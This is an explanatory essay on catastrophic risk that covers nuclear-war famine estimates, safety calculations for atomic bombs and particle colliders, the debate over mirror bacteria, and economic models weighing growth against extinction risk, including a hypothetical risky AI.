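Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. In a 2022 paper in Nature Food, Lili Xia and colleagues started from estimates of how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. They used a climate model to estimate the resulting cold and darkness, and crop and fishery models to estimate the loss of food. They then calculated how many people the remaining food could keep alive, using the 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

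| War | Soot | Deaths from the explosions and fires | People without enough food to survive after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

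Critics mostly dispute the estimated amount of soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the climate hardly changed. Researchers who work with Xia replied that the Los Alamos group had modeled a suburb with too little to burn. Evidence from real fires is mixed. The smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low, but smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere and rose further as the sun heated it.

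Xia's group assumed in its food calculation that countries would stop trading food and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. If people adapted well, many more would survive. But the model leaves out the loss of fertilizer, fuel and machinery, which would make harvests smaller. The figure of 5.3 billion could therefore be much too high, but it isn't safe to assume that famine would add little to the direct deaths.

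### Adding up nuclear weapons

If we counted only past harm, nuclear weapons would seem a modest evil. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Fallout from tests may have killed more since, but the total is far below the 73 million deaths of World War II. If the weapons also prevented a third world war, they might by this measure be one of the most beneficial inventions ever.

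Suppose the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 0.1 percent a year and such a war would kill 5 billion people. The expected toll is then 5 million deaths a year, so even in a year without war, the expected harm from nuclear weapons exceeds the recorded harm of their whole history. If the war caused no famine, it would kill 360 million people, and the expected toll would be 360,000 deaths a year.

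The same calculation should include deterrence. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, the great powers would fight a war that killed 70 million people about once a century, and that the weapons prevent every such war. They then save an average of 700,000 lives a year. The break-even annual probability of a full-scale nuclear war is 700,000 divided by the number of people it would kill. If it would kill 5 billion, the break-even probability is 0.014 percent, which is below Hellman's whole range, so the weapons do more expected harm than good. If it would kill 360 million, the break-even probability is about 0.19 percent, which is in the middle of the published estimates, so the expected harm could be larger or smaller than the good.

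This calculation assumes that deterrence had a large benefit. The political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons made little difference after 1945, because the memory of World War II was enough to keep the great powers from fighting. If the weapons prevented only a tenth of the wars in the example, both thresholds would fall by a factor of ten. But a great-power war without nuclear weapons might have killed far more than 70 million people. The long peace is consistent with all these views.

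### What two cases can show

Both histories support the optimists in one respect, because people did correct course. They stopped making nearly all CFCs within a few decades and cut the number of nuclear warheads by more than 80 percent. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work so well. In the Bocconi University essay, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that humans usually learn from such surprises and fix them. He adds that these corrections are not automatic and that a fix may cause harm of its own. CFCs, for example, had replaced poisonous refrigerants. Manufacturers then replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

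The CFC problem was also unusually easy to solve. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Berger and Oehlsen say that no single country had an incentive to stop alone, but the Environmental Protection Agency calculated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined. The harm also developed slowly, which left 13 years between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty. By contrast, a country that gives up nuclear weapons alone may put itself in danger, and once missiles are in the air, there are only minutes to correct a mistake.

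We also can't estimate from two cases how often societies correct course in time. Writers choose CFCs because the story has a visible ozone hole, a Nobel Prize and a successful treaty. They are less likely to choose a chemical whose harm nobody has noticed yet, or a warning that led to a costly ban and turned out to be wrong. The record of nuclear near-misses is also incomplete. The public learned only in 2002 how close B-59 may have come to firing, and some nuclear states have released almost nothing about their false alarms.

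Still, the known near-misses are some evidence of how great the risk was. A 2014 report from Chatham House, a British research institute, described 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when someone came close to using nuclear weapons. If each had carried an even chance of war, the chance of avoiding war all 13 times would have been about 1 in 8,000, so most of them were probably less dangerous than that. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of war, the chance of avoiding it every time would have been 25 percent, and at 1 percent each, 88 percent. The same list of incidents is therefore compatible with both sound safeguards and luck. To decide between these explanations, we would have to know what Savitsky would have done without Arkhipov on board, and what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

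## Safety calculations made before the experiment

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no near-misses to study when they wondered whether testing it would kill everyone, so they tried to work out the answer from the laws of physics. Scientists have since taken the same approach to particle colliders and to a kind of bacterium that does not exist yet.

### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

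In 1942, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse into helium. Fusion releases energy, which could heat nearby nuclei until they fused too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Nitrogen was a bigger worry, because air is mostly nitrogen and its nuclei also release energy when they react.

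A fire spreads only if it heats the material around it faster than the heat escapes. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin applied this rule to nitrogen in a report dated 1946, a year after the first bomb test, though physicists had studied the question during the war. The energy gained depends on how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react. Nobody had measured this, so they assumed a rate as high as they thought possible. They then calculated the energy lost as radiation from hot electrons in the air. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it would escape without heating anything nearby.

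They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. It falls as the air gets hotter, and its lowest value was about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees Celsius, where the air would still lose about 60 percent more energy than it gained.

No bomb of the time could have made enough air that hot. By the report's figures, heating a ball of air 57 meters in radius to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. The Hiroshima bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that no "self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

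Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood returned to the question with better data and found that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the air or the oceans.

The often-repeated claim that the Manhattan Project went ahead with a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton and published his recollections in 1959. In Buck's account, three in a million was the most risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size has an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths, even if we ignore future generations. But Compton also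 said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The two remarks are consistent only if he regarded three in a million as practically zero.

The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss and does not estimate a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, replied in 1976 that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. He was right in the sense that the laws of physics either allow the air to burn or they don't, but there was still some probability that the physicists were wrong about what those laws allow.

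### The Castle Bravo test

On March 1, 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test to show that experts in a hard science can make a serious error even when they know the stakes are high.

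An error by a factor of 2.5 would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6. Bravo's designers had assumed that a reaction would contribute almost nothing. The ignition report was much better protected against this kind of mistake, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed that nitrogen would react about as fast as it possibly could. But that assumption could not account for a process that none of them had thought of.

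### Particle colliders

A particle collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together, which concentrates a great deal of energy in a tiny space. Some people feared that these collisions could destroy the Earth, both before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000 and before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a lower energy state, in a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and leave nothing alive. It might also produce a strangelet, a clump of the strange matter in Bostrom's "surprising strangelets", which would convert the planet into more strange matter.

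Eric Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson on what a strangelet disaster would require. Strangelets would have to exist, which is conceivable, and form reasonably stable lumps, which is unlikely. They would have to be negatively charged, though theory strongly favors a positive charge. RHIC would also have to be able to make them, which is exceedingly unlikely. Each condition makes a disaster less probable, but physicists understood strange matter too poorly to estimate any of these probabilities reliably.

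The cosmic-ray argument avoids this problem. Fast particles from space have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Moon would probably no longer exist.

This argument has a gap, because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon would produce a strangelet moving so fast that it might pass through. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider could produce a slow one, which would have more time to react. In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to close the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions until they became part of newly forming stars, which would then explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, and this limits how many dangerous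 strangelets can form naturally. From this limit, they calculated that RHIC's risk was below 2 in a billion per year.

They called their result a safe and stringent bound. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Over ten years, the bound allows a risk of up to 2 in 100 million, which is up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. A laboratory would not normally run an experiment if it could promise only that no more than 120 people would die. Kent objected to treating the bound alone as sufficient reassurance. He did not claim that RHIC was too dangerous, and he accepted that the theoretical arguments against strangelets were generally thought convincing. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommended that one group of scientists make the case for safety and another look for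 flaws in it.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised the problem of survivorship, which Thomas later disputed. They based their estimate on when the Earth formed rather than on its survival. If catastrophes constantly wiped out regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was hit. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare. They calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that such a catastrophe strikes a given planet less than once in a billion years. Because the relevant collisions happen far more often in nature than in colliders, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year.

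Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this calculation contains a fundamental error, because it works only if a catastrophe would prevent a planet from forming as effectively as it would destroy an existing one. If catastrophes destroy only finished planets, and intelligent life takes about four billion years to evolve, then a planet must survive the same four billion years of danger whether it formed early or late. We could then infer nothing about how great that danger was from the date when the Earth formed.

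The LHC's critics worried mainly about black holes. Physicists had expected any that formed to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporating. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would decay. If they didn't, those made by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge that would stop them inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety. If they were both stable and uncharged, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

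Neither collider has destroyed anything so far, but such a short record is very weak evidence about small risks.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Mangano has spoken of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody should be that confident, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater. Ord and his co-authors worked out how to account for such mistakes.

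Let *X* be the disaster, and let *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. If the disaster happens, the argument was either sound or not, so the total probability is the sum of the two cases: P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*). The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*),

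where P(*X*|*A*) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. A safety report can tell us only this number.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 to the total risk, or just under one in a billion. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about 1.001 in a million, roughly 1,000 times the report's figure. If the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the total would still be one in a million.

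A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a safety calculation is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on getting them right. The strangelet calculation had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the calculation was meant to establish.

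Scientists can also calculate correctly from a bad model, as they did before Castle Bravo, or from an incomplete theory. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the example, raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 increases the total risk to 1 in 10,000, while lowering it to 1 in a million reduces the total to 1 in 500 million. No one can look this number up, and the record of past colliders is little help because most of them ran at energies already known to be safe.

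Most flaws in a safety argument don't make a disaster likely. Suppose that nine flaws in ten are slips that raise a one-in-a-billion risk to 1 in 100 million, and that the tenth leaves the argument worthless. We would then have to rely on what we believed before reading it. If we thought there was a 1 percent chance of disaster, the average risk across all flaws is about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of this risk comes from the worthless arguments, so it depends on how plausible the disaster seemed beforehand. Even if the cosmic-ray argument failed, Glashow and Wilson's conditions would still make a strangelet disaster seem implausible.

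Ord's group worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths to the highest acceptable risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the risk of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people alive would have to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. The group thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the last word.

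Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. But not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. The objection that the number is a guess is also weak. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who manage risks often have only imprecise and disputed expert judgments, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

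Scientists can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument by finding a second argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Real arguments are rarely independent, because they share theories and sometimes authors. Even so, Giddings and Mangano's three arguments are much more reassuring together than any one would be alone.

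### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report with the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had earlier seen this as a long-term goal, but changed their minds after studying the dangers.

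Their main reason is that living things recognize each other's molecules by shape. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes the scientists as writing that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. A disaster of that size could easily outweigh all the good that technology has done.

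Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, make the most recent case for this view. Neither is neutral, since Cooper helped write the 2024 report and Sweere works for a fund that organizes discussions of the danger. They point out that researchers have studied mirror molecules for decades and understand the way many of them interact with ordinary life. But researchers have only been able to test the parts of the argument separately. Nobody knows how well the immune defenses that don't depend on molecular shape would make up for those that do.

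There is also no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because as far as anyone knows, mirror bacteria have never existed in nature. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that scientists can't grow most of the world's microbes in a laboratory, and that some of these could conceivably be mirror organisms. If so, the rest of life already copes with them, and the danger is probably smaller. Imperiale and Casadevall stress that they have no evidence of this.

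Other scientists think the warning goes too far. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, has called the feared scenarios exaggerated, according to enikos.gr's *Mirror life*. The Week's *Mirror bacteria could pose major health risks* reports that Tom Ellis of Imperial College London told CNN the risks were "very speculative" at such an early stage. A modeling study described in Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* suggests that mirror organisms would struggle to find enough food in the wild. Cooper and Sweere agree that the organisms would probably grow slowly, but argue that they could still spread if very little killed them.

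These objections lower the risk, but probably not by enough. Suppose an escaped mirror bacterium would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that killed at least a billion people if the argument for danger is sound, and would be harmless otherwise. Someone who gives the argument only a 1-in-5 chance of being sound should still put the risk from an escape at 10 percent. Strong doubt about the argument for danger therefore only divides the risk by five, whereas doubt about the safety argument in the earlier example multiplied it by 1,000.

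The benefits of mirror bacteria also look small. They might produce mirror molecules cheaply for long-lasting drugs, but chemists can already make many such molecules without them. Suppose mirror bacteria would save 10,000 lives that other methods could not, and a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The expected deaths would equal the lives saved if the probability of catastrophe were about 1 in 100,000. If an escape has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance of an escape must be below 1 in 10,000 for the benefits to outweigh the risk. That would be hard to promise. Cooper and Sweere cite a study that found roughly 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which people caused exposures to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident.

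By 2026, most official bodies that had examined mirror life favored preventing it. In March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. The US National Academies' more cautious *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) finds that artificial cells do not generally create new kinds of risk, but gives mirror life as a case where governments may need to discuss rules before the technology exists. RAND researchers went further. In a strategy summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

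In July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Neither the policy nor any binding international agreement bans privately funded work. Scientists disagree about how early in the research a ban should apply because, according to The Straits Times, some of the techniques that could lead to a mirror bacterium also produce useful mirror molecules.

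## Economic models of growth that carries a risk of extinction

Mirror bacteria are easy to give up, because chemists can get many of the benefits in other ways. The choice is harder if a technology might make everyone many times richer but might also kill everyone. Economists have built models to study how much risk of extinction a society would accept for higher income, and whether slowing down would make it safer.

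Economists compare money with survival using utility, a number for how good a year of someone's life is. They usually set the utility of being dead at zero. Extra income adds utility, but each further dollar adds less than the one before. The models' results depend on how quickly these gains shrink more than on almost anything else.

### When to stop a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises consumption per person by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance per year of killing everyone. (He is not the Jones who worked with Summers on the returns to research.) A society can run the AI for as many years as it likes. If people are still alive when the society turns it off, they keep their new standard of living forever and face no further risk.

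Suppose consumption starts at *c*₀ and grows at rate *g*, and the yearly risk of extinction is *d*. After *T* years, consumption is *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*dT*). Expected utility is e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the yearly utility of someone who consumes *c*.

One more year of AI costs *d* × *u*(*c*), because there is a chance *d* that everyone loses a life worth *u*(*c*) a year. It gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), because consumption rises by *g* × *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The society should stop when the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when

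*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / *d*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio today is about 6. The right side is 10% / 1%, or 10. So Americans should run the AI until they are rich enough for the ratio to rise from 6 to 10.

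How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, usually written γ, which measures how quickly the gains from extra consumption shrink. With a curvature of 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The ratio is then 6 + log(*c*/*c*₀), using the natural logarithm, and reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That growth takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

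With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is now consumption as a multiple of today's level. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The ratio is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. So the society stops after only four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

| Curvature | Years of AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
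|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, *g* / *d* is 5. The ratio compared with it is already higher than 5, so the society should never turn the AI on, whichever of these curvatures is right. The same holds for any yearly risk above about 1.7 percent.

With log utility, stopping after 40 years raises expected utility only from 6 to 6.7 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Stopping after 20 years would raise it to 6.55, with an 18 percent chance of extinction. The society could therefore cut the risk almost in half and keep nearly four-fifths of the gain. Anyone who thinks extinction is even slightly worse than the model assumes has a good reason to stop much earlier than 40 years.

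Rich and poor people would also disagree about how long to run the AI. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a ratio of 2.5 and would want to run it for more than 11 years. Someone who consumes twice the average has a ratio of 13 and would not want to start.

### If the technology also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when people start using the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. If the utility function has a curvature of 2, a society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent to raise growth to 10 percent a year.

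Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1 percent. It would increase utility from 6 to 7, so if the alternative were today's standard of living forever, people should accept a risk of 1 in 7, or about 14 percent. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain. After discounting, the gain from ordinary growth is worth half the gain from infinite consumption now, which halves the acceptable risk.

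The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also improves medicine. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a curvature of 2 and growth of 10 percent, this would raise the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer lives, since the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 26 percent if mortality falls but growth does not speed up. This is because people who are already well off gain little from more consumption, while a second century of life is worth about as much to them as the first.

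Bostrom's break-even probability of 97 percent also came from longer lives, and it fell sharply once the calculation included future generations. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, because people would be risking an endless future for wealth that ordinary growth would bring later anyway. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent in Jones's example, because every later generation would live longer too.

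This last result assumes that mortality would stay at 1 percent forever without AI, which is hard to believe. If ordinary medicine halved mortality after 50 years, the acceptable risk would fall from 91 to about 22 percent in that example, and from 29 to about 20 percent in the example with normal discounting. So longer lives are a strong reason to accept some risk, but mostly for people who would die before slower methods could help them.

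Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer, which he says may be the best choice. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. The many people who think the first is much worse should accept less risk than he calculates.

### Why richer societies may choose safety

In an earlier paper, *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones asked how economic growth should change when new technologies can kill people. He argued that as a society gets richer, it may be best to slow growth or move researchers into work that saves lives.

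A rich society has more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from another invention, because the value of life can rise faster than consumption. If the utility function has a curvature of 2, doubling consumption can raise the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 13, and each of those years of consumption is itself twice as large.

One version of the 2016 model resembles Russian roulette, in that each new technology carries a chance of catastrophe. Suppose each technology raises consumption by 2 percent and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. A society should stop inventing when the ratio reaches 2% / 0.1%, or 20. With a curvature of 2, this happens once consumption has tripled, after about 55 inventions and a total risk of around 5 percent. With log utility, it happens only after 700 inventions and a total risk of 50 percent, when people consume more than a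 million times as much as today.

If curvature is above 1, as many economists estimate, there is some reason to expect people to become more careful as they get richer. But this is a claim about what they should do, and a government that neglects the interests of most of its citizens, or fears a rival, may not do it.

### Faster growth through a time of perils

In Jones's models, people are safe if they stop inventing. But stopping does not remove any dangerous technologies that already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this point in *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue that faster growth often makes long-term survival more likely, where survival means avoiding extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

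They first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology. If that rate never falls close to zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast technology advances. People can have a long future only if they are living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a limited period in which technology is dangerous and protection is still weak. Faster progress would then get them through it sooner, as in Tabarrok's argument about antidotes.

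Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years at the present pace, with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. The total risk is about 9.5 percent, or 4.9 percent if all technology advances twice as fast. If technology stops halfway, the danger never ends, so a catastrophe eventually happens. Reversing technological progress would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a world reset to 1924, which might be safer than ours for a while but would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

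Tabarrok had to assume that the antidotes would come, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why a society might become safer even if every new technology is dangerous. In their main example, the hazard rate is proportional to *C*² / *A*, where *A* is the most that people could consume with current technology and *C* is what they actually consume. People use the difference to reduce risk, for instance by detecting new diseases or giving up risky production methods.

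If *A* doubles and people consume all of the gain, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consuming the same amount and spend the gain on safety, it halves. If they consume 41 percent more and spend the rest on safety, it stays the same. A poor society spends nothing on safety because it needs the consumption, so risk rises at first. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and the future is worth more, so they spend more on safety and risk falls. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls with income a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality.

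Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated this with a curvature of 1.5, growth in *A* of 2 percent a year, and a hazard rate today of about 0.1 percent. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today was about 65 percent. A sudden leap in technology equal to ten years of growth raised that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people skipped ten dangerous years.

In the long run, the share of *A* that people in this model consume falls by 1.2 percent a year, so they end up spending nearly everything they could consume on safety. Their consumption still grows, but by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2 percent. I am not confident that real governments would do this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think that figure is far too low as a measure of all safety spending.

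### Objections to the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad considered an early version of this model the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an account of one of his papers. In that version, consumption caused the danger. But Thorstad objected that new technology probably causes the worst risks, so consuming less might not make a society safer.

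In the 2024 version, the danger depends on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this version withstands his criticism. It still assumes that safety spending can outpace the danger from new technology. If the hazard rate were proportional to *C*² × *A* instead of *C*² / *A*, the risk would keep rising even if consumption stayed constant. People could survive indefinitely only if their consumption fell toward zero, which would be a disaster too.

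Another objection is that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear each other. One participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of the first draft, pointed out that this fear can lead governments to spend on war no matter how much people consume. This seems right for nuclear weapons, since the countries with the largest arsenals have included some of the richest. In that case, wealth would help only if it also made it easier for governments to trust each other or enforce agreements.

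Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policies and protective tools improve over time, regardless of how fast other technology advances. In that case, speeding up dangerous technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero. Von Neumann's point that human habits don't speed up along with machines is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it, as when physicists test a new kind of bomb. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if people who hurry make more mistakes, going faster can increase it. Suppose that doubling the speed of progress quadruples the yearly risk, from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. The dangerous century shrinks to 50 years, but the total risk rises from 9.5 to 18 percent.

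If existing technologies and new experiments are both dangerous, the safest speed of progress may be somewhere in the middle. Let *s* be the speed of progress compared with today. Suppose existing technologies contribute 0.1/*s* to the total hazard and new experiments contribute 0.025 × *s*. The risk of catastrophe is then 19 percent at half today's speed, 11.8 percent at today's speed, 9.5 percent at double speed and 11.8 percent at four times the speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that this rate is always positive if existing technologies carry any risk.

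This conclusion is about the chance of surviving indefinitely, but how long a civilization lasts also matters. A society that stopped growing at a hazard rate of 1 in 100,000 a year would last another 100,000 years on average, while one that grew until the rate was 1 in 1,000 would then last only about 1,000 more. Both have zero chance of surviving forever if those rates never fall, but almost anyone would prefer the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten a civilization's life in this way.

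### Ord's argument about the end of progress

In Ord's example of a ten-year future, a burst of progress raises total quality of life from 55 to 65 if the date of the end is fixed, but lowers it to 54 if the end comes a year sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's time of perils differs from both cases because each year in it carries some risk, and faster progress removes some of those years. The end has no fixed date, and it doesn't have to follow from progress.

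This can matter much more than the year that Ord's burst of progress skips. If skipping one year at today's level of technology avoids a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, and humanity would otherwise last another million years, then skipping that year adds 1,000 expected years. If extinction instead comes from an invention that people are certain to make and certain not to survive, skipping the year brings no such gain, and Ord's answer of 54 is right.

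His totals are also less alarming when we combine them. The burst gains 10 units if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if progress brings the end nearer, so on average it is a good bet unless the chance of the second case is above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. The threshold is this high because people lose a year at today's low quality but may gain one at a much higher quality. If quality instead started at 10 and rose to 19, the burst would gain or lose 10 units, and the break-even probability would be 50 percent. So the argument is strongest for people who think life is already good and won't get many times better.

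Discounting can hide the problem completely. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the future that totals 54 scores higher than the one that totals 55, because its good years come sooner. In his essay for Forethought, Ord finds this troubling because the case for faster progress would then rest on impatience, to the detriment of the people who live at the end.

Ord points out that technology seems to have added larger risks than natural disasters such as asteroids, which weakens the reply that progress protects people from such disasters. A more promising reply is that we should speed up only some kinds of progress. But if speeding up everything would do 1 unit of net harm, and speeding up protective technology alone would do 3 units of good, then speeding up the rest must do 4 units of harm. Advocates of this reply should therefore be willing to slow some technologies down.

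### How much risk from AI is acceptable?

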